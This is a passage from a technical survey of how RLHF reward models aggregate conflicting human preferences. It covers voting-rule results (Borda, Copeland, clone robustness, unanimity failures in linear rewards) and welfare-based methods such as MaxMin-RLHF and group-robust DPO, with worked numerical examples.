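The policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$. Therefore, the higher a response's Borda score, the more training increases its relative frequency. A response with a lower score can still be the most frequent if the starting model gave it a high enough probability.

In the colour example, red's lead over blue is small. If the starting model names the three colours equally often and $\tau = 1$, the trained policy answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With $\tau = 0.1$, red rises to about 95% and blue falls below 5%. With $\tau = 0.01$, blue appears less than once in ten trillion answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose values of $\tau$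 between 0.01 and 0.1.

Strong optimisation also magnifies small random errors in the scores. In a three-way Condorcet cycle the correct scores are equal, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that randomness in training will probably leave one response slightly ahead. When $\tau = 0.01$, an error of 0.05 points becomes odds of about 148 to 1. The model would then give the same answer almost every time, even though its users had no collective favourite.

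Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *preference collapse* in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It refers to the extreme case in which minority preferences practically disappear from the output. They stress a different cause, the starting model, which can distort the result even when the reward model is perfect and $\tau = 1$. In that case, the trained policy's odds between two responses equal the starting model's odds multiplied by the users' odds. Suppose users prefer one response by 70 to 30, but the starting model produces the other 99 times as often. After training, the response most users prefer still appears only about 2% of the time.

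Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They drew pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because each added token (a word or part of a word) lowers a response's probability. This makes the finding less worrying for disagreements about values, since a model that rarely produces a particular long text may still often express the same view in other words.

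Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for varied output, at least among responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This reward is set at exactly the strength that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences. On Llama-2-7B with $\tau = 1$, the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best result was a smaller drop, from 1.53 to 1.33, and responses became almost twice as long. Divergence is also measured against the reward model, so in the colour example a policy with a perfect score would still answer red more often than blue.

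Slocum and colleagues separate the KL penalty's pull towards the starting model from its effect on variety. With a separate weight $\alpha$ for variety, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^{*}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\alpha}\,e^{\,r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Ordinary training is the case $\alpha=\tau$. Setting $\alpha=1$ and keeping $\tau$ small makes the output match the users' split between two responses almost exactly, with only a weak influence from the starting model. For instance, the 99-to-1 imbalance above shrinks to about 1.6 to 1 when $\tau = 0.1$.

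In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, however, the best results lay between ordinary training and $\alpha=1$, because quality declined as variety increased. They suggest that label noise may be one reason, since a policy that reproduces a split in the labels also reproduces any mistakes in them.

Both papers trace the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but dropping the penalty without replacing it would reduce variety further. The policy would then always give the response with the highest score, even if only 51% of users prefer it.

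### Majority votes as training labels

When several annotators have judged the same pair, training only on the majority's preference changes the voting rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the reward model then follows the *Copeland rule*, ranking responses by the number of rivals they beat in a majority comparison. This follows from the Borda theorem because the majority vote replaces every $P(y\succ z)$ with 1 or 0, so the average for a response is the share of majority contests it wins.

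A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so it always comes first. In the colour example, blue now has two wins, red one and green none. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already combine labels in this way.

The vote discards the size of the majority. Splits of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 give the same label, and the unanimous preference for red over green counts for no more than the three-to-two preference for blue over red. The gaps between scores also stop reflecting how many people agreed. The three majority labels fit the order blue, red, green perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. How far they move depends on when the developer stops training, or on a penalty for large scores. Xiao and colleagues recognise the disadvantage for minorities. They argue that if five voters divide three to two, a model that always produces the majority's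 choice ignores the other two entirely.

They also offer an explanation of why standard training works well in practice despite the Borda result. To save money, developers usually have only one annotator judge each pair. Every observed preference is then 1 or 0 without any vote, so the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites this result directly after the Borda theorem. The two results are compatible, but the Condorcet winner in the second is the majority winner in the collected labels, which may not be the majority winner among users.

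The difference is large in the colour example. If a different randomly chosen person judges each pair, blue wins both of its comparisons in 36% of cases, red wins both in 40%, and the remaining 24% produce a cycle. So red is the Condorcet winner in the data slightly more often than blue, even though a majority prefers blue. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's annotators did with four to nine responses at a time, the winner is that person's favourite. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts should also average over the people who labelled them, which brings its result closer to the Borda count. Collecting single labels saves money but does not make the model follow the majority of its users.

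The same distinction explains an apparent contradiction. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares reward training to finding Copeland winners and doesn't mention Borda. In its example, though, voters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and the two rules always agree on such preferences.

### An experiment with kept and discarded disagreement

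*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters affect a trained model. The study had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts, scoring five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, from 1 to 5. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, with about three raters per pair. Raters gave different scores in 85% of cases.

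The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. They trained some versions on only one group's ratings. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These effects are small, perhaps because people within each group also disagreed a good deal.

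Different ways of combining the ratings had larger effects on toxicity, compared with the same models before training:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each response | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods improve safety. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because averaging also removes the disagreement yet did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done worse because it ignores the strength of the ratings, so one rater's serious concern can affect an average but not a majority vote. The version trained on unanimous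 ratings probably did poorly because raters disagreed in 85% of cases, which left very little training data.

The experiment also differs from the theory. Participants rated responses one at a time instead of choosing between pairs, so the majority vote here is not the one that produces the Copeland rule. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Most importantly, men and women disagreed about how toxic the responses were, so the model with the lowest toxicity score does not necessarily represent both groups best. The researchers also set the models to give their single most likely answer, which makes it impossible to see whether less popular answers survived training.

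### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* as a way to find out where a single score hides disagreement. The reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In the simpler of two versions, this range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the probability that $y$ beats $z$ is

$$P(y\succ z)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right),$$

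where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most likely. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

Comparisons can reveal how spread out a response's scores are, because a divisive response does about equally well against strong and weak rivals. Blue beats both red and green 60% of the time, although red always beats green. Single scores cannot reproduce this pattern, but normal distributions can approximate it as closely as desired if blue's distribution is very wide compared with the gap between red and green. Blue's mean is then higher than red's, so the method also recovers the majority's favourite in this example.

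To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}.$$

A low $r^2$ means hidden context has a large effect. They tested the measure on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the normal distribution, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The other version gave lower values in the same order (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so a developer can use the measure to compare datasets but should not rely much on a single value.

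The method found a conflict that the researchers already knew about, between two sets of instructions. It is not yet known whether it would find conflicts between users' values as reliably. A low $r^2$ can come from random errors as well as conflicting values, because both count as hidden context, so a developer would still need repeat questions to tell them apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to make a reward model more cautious. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, in the version with a fixed list of scores, cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%. This caution makes sense when people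 disagree about whether an answer is harmful, but on matters of taste or opinion it would make answers even blander. In the colour example, blue's wide distribution would put its 1st percentile far below green's, so blue would come last even though it is the first choice of three people in five.

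## Near-duplicate responses and overruled unanimous preferences

The Borda theorem assumes that the list of responses is fixed and that each response has its own score. In practice, a language model writes the responses, which often include several versions of the same answer, and the reward model calculates every score from the same parameters. Near-duplicates can change which response wins. Shared parameters can lead the reward model to score a response above one that every user prefers to it.

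### How duplicates change the winner

Halpern and colleagues explain why sampled responses cluster. A language model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer to a prompt, but it can word each in many ways. A sample may therefore contain only a few different answers, each repeated in paraphrased, reordered or longer versions. The number of versions depends on how the developer samples and filters responses as well as on what people like. Exact copies are easy to find and merge, but near-copies are harder.

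Suppose 100 users rank three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food:

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Romance | Art | Food |
| 25 | Food | Art | Romance |
| 15 | Art | Food | Romance |

Romance wins 60% of its comparisons. Art wins 40% against romance and 75% against food, an average of 57.5%, and food wins 32.5% overall. Romance therefore gets the highest reward. Adding a paraphrase of the food description, so similar that users choose between the two versions at random, gives art a second opponent that it beats 75% of the time. Art's average rises to 63.3% while romance stays at 60%, so art now gets the highest reward, even though no user has changed their mind and 60 in 100 still rank romance first.

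In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed *independence of clones*, the condition that adding copies of a candidate should not change the outcome of an election. The Borda count does not meet this condition. Training on majority labels would have kept romance in first place here, because romance beats every other description by 60 to 40. Maximal lotteries, which a later section covers, are unaffected by exact copies, but approximate copies can change them.

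Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt Tideman's condition to reward models. They treat each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. For text, the point can be an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model calculates to represent a passage. They assume that a user's utility changes only gradually with distance, so each user values two very close responses almost equally. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta$, there is some distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has these effects:

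- No existing score changes by more than $\delta$.
- The new response's score is within $\delta$ of its neighbour's.

This is stricter than a condition that protects only the winner, because it covers every score. It applies when the data match the true population preferences, since with less data the extra comparisons could improve the estimates. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward training is not robust in this way. The Paris example shows why, since the paraphrase counts as a whole extra opponent however close it is to the original, and so the jump in art's win rate does not shrink as the two versions become more alike.

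### Weighting responses by the space they represent

The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give each response a weight $w(y)$, equal to the share of the response space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the sample. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),$$

plus a weighted penalty on large scores. Responses in a crowded region share the weight of that region.

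Their example places responses at three corners of a unit square, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last response is added at $(0.9,1)$, the copy receives 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, a little more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. The uneven split between the copies does little harm because users treat them almost identically.

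Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted training is robust to approximate clones. The method ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, so if the two food descriptions split the weight of one description, romance wins again. But the method is still a form of Borda count and keeps Borda's other properties. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, it would choose red over the majority's favourite, blue, if the colours took up equal shares of the space.

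The guarantee also depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the response space. An embedding might place a statement close to its denial because the two share most of their words, even though users feel very differently about them. It might also separate a short answer from a longer version that makes the same point. The share of space a response occupies need not reflect what people want to read. An eccentric answer with no close neighbours can receive a large weight, which gives it more influence over how the ordinary answers rank. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

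Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, adding the near-copies barely changed the rewards. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say ordinary answers to the prompt might not fall into such distinct groups. The test therefore doesn't measure how often duplicates change the result for real users.

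### A reward model that overrules everyone

When each response has its own score, standard training never reverses a unanimous preference. If every user ranks $y$ above $y'$, then $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every other response and wins their direct comparison, so $y$ has the higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee can fail when the reward model calculates scores from features.

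They call their setting *linear social choice*. Each response $y$ has a fixed list of $d$ numerical features, $x_y$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(y)=\theta\cdot x_y=\theta_1x_{y,1}+\dots+\theta_d x_{y,d}.$$

Training chooses the weights $\theta$. Each user also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, using their own weights. A developer builds a reward model of this kind by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer and training that layer while keeping the embeddings fixed. Many developers also train the embeddings, so the linear model is a simplification.

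For every user who prefers $y$ to $z$, training adds a loss $\ell(r(z)-r(y))$. Ge and colleagues assume that $\ell$ can fall below its value at zero, and that it is either convex and non-decreasing or strictly convex. They prove that, for any such loss, there is some set of responses and users for which training ranks $y'$ above $y$ although every user prefers $y$ to $y'$. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and most of its common alternatives. Collecting more data would not help, because the proof already assumes that training uses every user's complete ranking.

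Their construction uses two features and three pairs of near-copies. The numbers below fill in the distances that the proof leaves open:

| Feature | $a$ | $a'$ | $b$ | $b'$ | $c$ | $c'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60 users have weights $(1,3)$, so they rank the responses $a,a',b,b',c',c$. The other 40 have weights $(-1,0)$ and rank them $c',c,b',b,a',a$. All 100 prefer $c'$ to $c$. Bradley–Terry training produces weights of about 0.27 and 0.01, which give $c$ a score of 0 and $c'$ a score of about −0.003. The reward model therefore ranks $c$ above $c'$.

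It also fails *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can express. Here, the majority preferences form the ranking held by the 60 users.

The other comparisons cause this. Twelve of them are between responses from different pairs, such as $a$ and $b'$, and users split 60 to 40 on each. The loss on these twelve is smallest when the $a$ responses outscore the $b$ responses by about as much as the $b$ responses outscore the $c$ responses. The first feature alone produces this even spacing, so the second gets almost no weight. To put $c'$ above $c$, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first, which would spoil the fit on all twelve. Putting $c'$ and $c$ in the right order would hardly reduce the loss, because their features are almost the same.

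Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. When users disagree about a pair, a large difference in scores produces a high loss whichever response is ahead. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights, and within that limit, a larger influence for some comparisons leaves less for others. Comparisons that point in a common direction, or whose responses differ most in their features, have the greatest effect.

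One user is enough to show this when the length of $\theta$ is explicitly limited. Suppose a user with weights $(0.5,1)$ compares three responses, $d$ at $(1,0)$, $e$ at $(0,0)$ and $f$ at $(-0.1,0.1)$, and so ranks them $d,f,e$. If $\theta$ must have length 1, the user's own weights, rescaled to that length, order every pair correctly and have a total Bradley–Terry loss of 1.68. The weights that minimize the loss, about $(0.998,0.055)$, put $e$ above $f$ and have a loss of 1.34. Their loss is lower because they widen $d$'s lead over both $e$ and $f$, which outweighs getting the close comparison between $e$ and $f$ wrong.

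Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They suspect that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

A more flexible reward model raises the number of responses at which the problem can appear, but no fixed polynomial degree removes it. For polynomials of degree $k$, the proof uses $k(k+1)+2$ responses, so degree 10 takes 112. With at most $d+1$ responses, and no special alignment among their features, a linear reward can produce any pattern of score differences, so the Borda guarantee holds.

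### Attempts to restore unanimity

Majority labels protected romance from duplicates, and Ge and colleagues prove that training on them achieves pairwise majority consistency. But they also prove that in the linear setting, no rule based only on which response each majority prefers can guarantee unanimity. Such a rule treats a 51% majority and a 100% majority alike, so when no linear reward can satisfy every majority, it may violate a unanimous one.

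Ge and colleagues propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality* (LCPO), where Pareto optimality is their name for unanimity. LCPO fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the responses that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority. They prove that LCPO satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if most users do, and the winner still wins if a user ranks it higher.

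LCPO fills each place in the ranking by solving a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. The total number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses, so 2,000 responses could require about two million. LCPO also assumes that a linear reward can express each user's ranking. If that assumption is false, LCPO may be unable to put any response first. LCPO determines only the order of the responses, but training a language model's policy also depends on the distances between their scores. Many different weights produce the same order with different distances.

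Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. In the linear model, a user's choice between $y$ and $z$ depends only on the direction of the difference $x_y-x_z$. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions evenly and every difference has the same length. If at least two users have weights that point in different directions, training then preserves every unanimous preference, even on pairs missing from the data.

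The proof uses the symmetry of such data, which makes a user's contribution to the loss depend only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that user's weights. If $\theta$ reversed a unanimous preference, another set of weights with the same length would be at a smaller angle to every user's weights. That set would have a lower loss for every user, so $\theta$ could not have minimized the loss.

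The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. The guarantee also holds if lengths vary within a fixed limit, as long as they vary in the same way in every direction and for every user. But Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which coverage is even, lengths depend on direction and unanimity fails. Covering all directions evenly is much harder, because embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and real responses are unlikely to vary equally in all of them.

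Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. With only two types of user, it requires the reward to switch completely from one type's preferences to the other's when their shares cross 50%. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a linear reward has to bend to meet the conditions. They add a separate adjustment, or *slack*, to each response's score:

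$$r(y)=\theta\cdot x_y+s_y.$$

They then find the smallest total slack, $\sum|s_y|$, that makes every unanimous and majority preference hold by a margin of at least $\eta$. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method drops some of those preferences but never a unanimous one. This takes a single linear program, which has a solution for any set of user rankings.

For $m$ responses, the total slack never needs to exceed $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, and in some cases at least half of that is necessary. A small bound is not informative on its own, because choosing a smaller margin $\eta$ can make it as small as one likes. In the main experiment, with 2,000 responses and $\eta=0.00001$, the bound is 10 and the method used a total slack of about 0.002.

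Slack exists only for responses in the dataset, so the reward model cannot use it to score new ones. The researchers therefore developed a second version that also penalises the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by the full margin. After training, they keep the linear part and discard the slack, so the guarantee of unanimity no longer holds. The linear part depends only on which response each majority prefers, so Ge and colleagues' theorem about majority-only rules applies to it.

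Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups to agree on. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. The main test used 500 questions and embeddings with 768 features. Bradley–Terry training reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. The new method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, and took about a quarter of the time.

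The improvement in unanimity did not hold consistently when the researchers compressed the embeddings to fewer features. Bradley–Terry training reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the new method in five of eight such tests, including all four with 500 questions. With 500 features, for example, it reversed 3.3% and the new method reversed 5.1%. The new method still made fewer errors overall because it did better on non-unanimous majorities.

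The experiment also tested each method on the same rankings used to train it, so the results may not carry over to new responses. Both methods had to keep every weight between −1 and 1. This limit has little effect on the new method, which needs a margin of only 0.00001. But it may prevent Bradley–Terry training from reaching the score differences that best fit the data, and an explicit limit of this kind can itself reverse preferences.

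### How much the failure matters in practice

Halpern and colleagues consider perfect unanimity unlikely in practice and treat it as a minimum standard. Someone in a large population will nearly always disagree, so "unanimous" in a dataset usually means that a handful of people agreed. The error rates in the Habermas Machine test imply that about a quarter of the preferences there were unanimous among five people, compared with about 6% if everyone had ranked at random. Some of that agreement is probably accidental, so a reward model that learns from many similar responses should sometimes overrule five people.

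Unanimity is more common when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider training that judges responses against written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and they treat each principle as a voter. Three principles will often agree. If their unanimous preference were overruled, a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another would receive the higher reward.

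The damage also depends on the size of the error. In the six-response example, the worse response $c$ scores only about 0.003 points higher than $c'$. If the starting model produces both equally often, even strong optimisation with $\tau=0.01$ makes $c$ only 1.3 times as common as $c'$. The proofs for polynomials and neural networks also rely on a pair of near-copies, and choosing the worse of two near-copies usually matters little.

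A more serious case would involve two clearly different responses and a quality that every user values but few comparisons test. If nearly all the comparisons in a dataset concern style and only a few concern the safety of medical advice, the direction that represents safety could be weak even though the responses differ a great deal. A developer could look for such cases by collecting several judgements on each new pair of responses and checking whether the reward model reverses unanimous ones by large margins.

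## Explicit welfare rules for users in known groups

Standard reward training fits scores to users' pooled choices, which combines their preferences as a by-product. The developer can instead record which group of users made each choice, estimate a separate reward for each group, and combine the rewards with a welfare function. The trade-off between groups then appears in a formula that outsiders can read and dispute.

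### Average, product and minimum

Let $V_g(\pi)$ be the expected utility that group $g$ gets from policy $\pi$, and let $w_g$ be the group's share of all users. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study three welfare functions. With weights for group size, they are:

- average utility, $\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)$
- the Nash product, $\prod_g V_g(\pi)^{w_g}$
- the utility of the worst-off group, $\min_g V_g(\pi)$, which the *maximin* rule makes as high as possible

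If all utilities are positive, one formula connects the three. This is the power mean,

$$W_\rho(\pi)=\Big(\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

The formula gives the average at $\rho=1$, approaches the Nash product as $\rho$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $\rho$ falls towards $-\infty$. Lower values of $\rho$ give more weight to gains for badly served groups.

Suppose that one group contains 70% of users and another 30%, and that the developer must choose among three responses:

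| Response | Utility for the 70% | Utility for the 30% | Average | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The average picks A, the Nash product picks B, and maximin picks C. The Nash product depends on proportional changes, and moving from A to B lowers the majority's utility by a fifth while quadrupling the minority's. Within the power-mean family, A wins when $\rho$ is above about 0.68 and C wins only when $\rho$ is below about −5.1. Standard reward training would also favour A, since 70 users in 100 rank the responses A, B, C.

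The weights can matter as much as the formula. Zhong and colleagues give every group the same weight regardless of size, and acknowledge that this is a normative choice. With equal weights, B also has the highest average, at 0.60 compared with 0.55 for A.

The result also depends on whether the developer applies the formula to each response or to the policy as a whole. Zhong and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size. One values responses X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons are tied on every pair, so a single reward model trained on them would not favour the compromise, Y. If the developer keeps the groups' rewards separate and allows only one fixed response, the Nash product and maximin both select Y. But a policy that gave X half the time and Z half the time would do just as well on both formulas, because each group would still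 get 0.5 on average. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the groups' rewards for each response before averaging over responses. Under maximin, X and Z then score 0, and only Y scores 0.5.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to language models. They began with a theorem about pooled training, which assumes that every group's reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that pooled training finds and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$ alone. Then

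$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-w_u)}{4D},$$

where $D$ limits the size of the features and $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. When there are only two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences, a measure that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. For groups of 70% and 30%, the bound is more than twice as large for the minority. A second step turns this gap into a loss of utility, relative to a policy trained for that group alone. The guaranteed loss is larger for small or distinctive groups and under a weak KL penalty.

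Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward. But the result compares a single model with a separate model for each group, and no single model can match all the separate models when the groups want different things. Maximin training also leaves gaps, and only changes which groups they affect.

Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a number of groups and start a reward model for each.
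2. Assign each user to the group whose reward model gives that user's choices the highest probability.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned users, and return to step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Calculate the current policy's average reward under each reward model and find the lowest.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, subject to the KL penalty, and return to step 4.

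Steps 2 and 3 are a form of *expectation–maximisation*, a standard way to fit data when the group labels are missing.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. However, the two groups were hardly in conflict because each was indifferent to what the other cared about, so other welfare functions might have worked as well.

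The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the users. Each of three datasets contained two groups with different preferences, and the clustering assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the balance between groups in the data for a single reward model. As the ratio of majority to minority data rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while its accuracy on the majority's choices rose from 67% to 72%.

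GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of wins, with group B as the minority in the unbalanced data:

| Dataset and group | Maximin | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| P1, group B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| P2, group A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| P2, group B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
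| P3, group A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| P3, group B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The reward models behind maximin were trained on an even mix of users, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 column. In that comparison, group B gained two to eight percentage points. With only 50 evaluation prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so gains of this size could be chance. The drop between the 1:1 and 10:1 columns is more consistent, and it suggests that unbalanced data hurts minorities and that a developer could correct much of that harm by giving the groups equal weight in ordinary training.

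### Data requirements and later methods

Zhong and colleagues asked how much data a developer needs to apply a welfare function reliably. They assume that the developer knows which group made each choice and that each group's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. They also assume that the groups' weights all lie in a shared subspace with only $r$ dimensions. Every group's data then helps to locate the subspace, after which each group has only $r$ numbers of its own to estimate. With $M$ groups and $n$ comparisons from each, the error in any group's reward is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

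$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Separate estimates would have errors of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, so sharing helps most when $r$ is small and there are many groups.

Zhong and colleagues avoid relying on reward estimates that are too high by chance. They score each candidate policy using the least favourable rewards still consistent with the data, then choose the policy with the highest score. Their bound on the resulting loss of welfare shrinks at the same rate for all three welfare functions, so by this measure maximin needs no more data than the average does. However, the bound depends on the group whose data is least informative about the best policy's responses. In a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts, nine possible responses and no language model, more data brought their method closer to the highest possible Nash product. Pooled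 training stayed well short of it even when every group had equal weight.

Park and colleagues also cluster users whose groups are unknown, and they analyse how many clusters to form. With more clusters, the users in each are more alike, but each reward model has less data. The best number therefore depends partly on the size of the dataset, and need not match the number of distinct groups in society.

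Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt the worst-group idea to DPO, which has no separate reward model. They minimise the highest loss of any group,

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi),$$

where $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s choices. After each comparison, the algorithm increases the weight of the group it came from according to the loss, then uses that weight to update the policy. Groups with persistently high losses thus come to dominate training. On survey data about global opinions, the method improved results for the groups that ordinary DPO served worst.

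Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, Ramesh and colleagues put the user's group in the prompt, so one model can give different groups different responses instead of a compromise. A group can also have high loss without having low utility. If its members choose at random, its expected loss cannot fall below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, even under the policy that suits them best, while a consistent group's loss can approach zero. The algorithm may therefore concentrate on the group with the noisiest answers even when the model serves another group worse.

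Work since 2025 has mainly made welfare methods more efficient and flexible. *MPO* (2025) cites practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and combines policies that developers have already trained for different preferences. Zhong and colleagues report that Xiong and Singh (2025) made optimising different welfare functions one after another more efficient, and that Lee, Sun and Liu (2026) replaced fixed groups with user characteristics that can vary with context.

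### Who counts as a group, and how much power it gets

Developers often know users' age, sex or country, but these labels may miss much of the disagreement between users, as the small gaps between groups in the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues suggest. A welfare function applied to such groups would protect each group's average member and do little for members who differ from that average.

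Inferring groups from choices avoids this problem but needs enough choices from each user. GPT-4 can simulate two sharply different types of user, but real people often give only a few answers and do not always answer the same way twice. The clusters may also reflect something trivial, such as a taste for long answers. One reply is that clusters do not have to match social categories, so if users are divided over length, the developer has to settle that disagreement. Another option is to treat each person as a group, which the framework of Zhong and colleagues allows, and rely on shared structure to make up for the lack of data.

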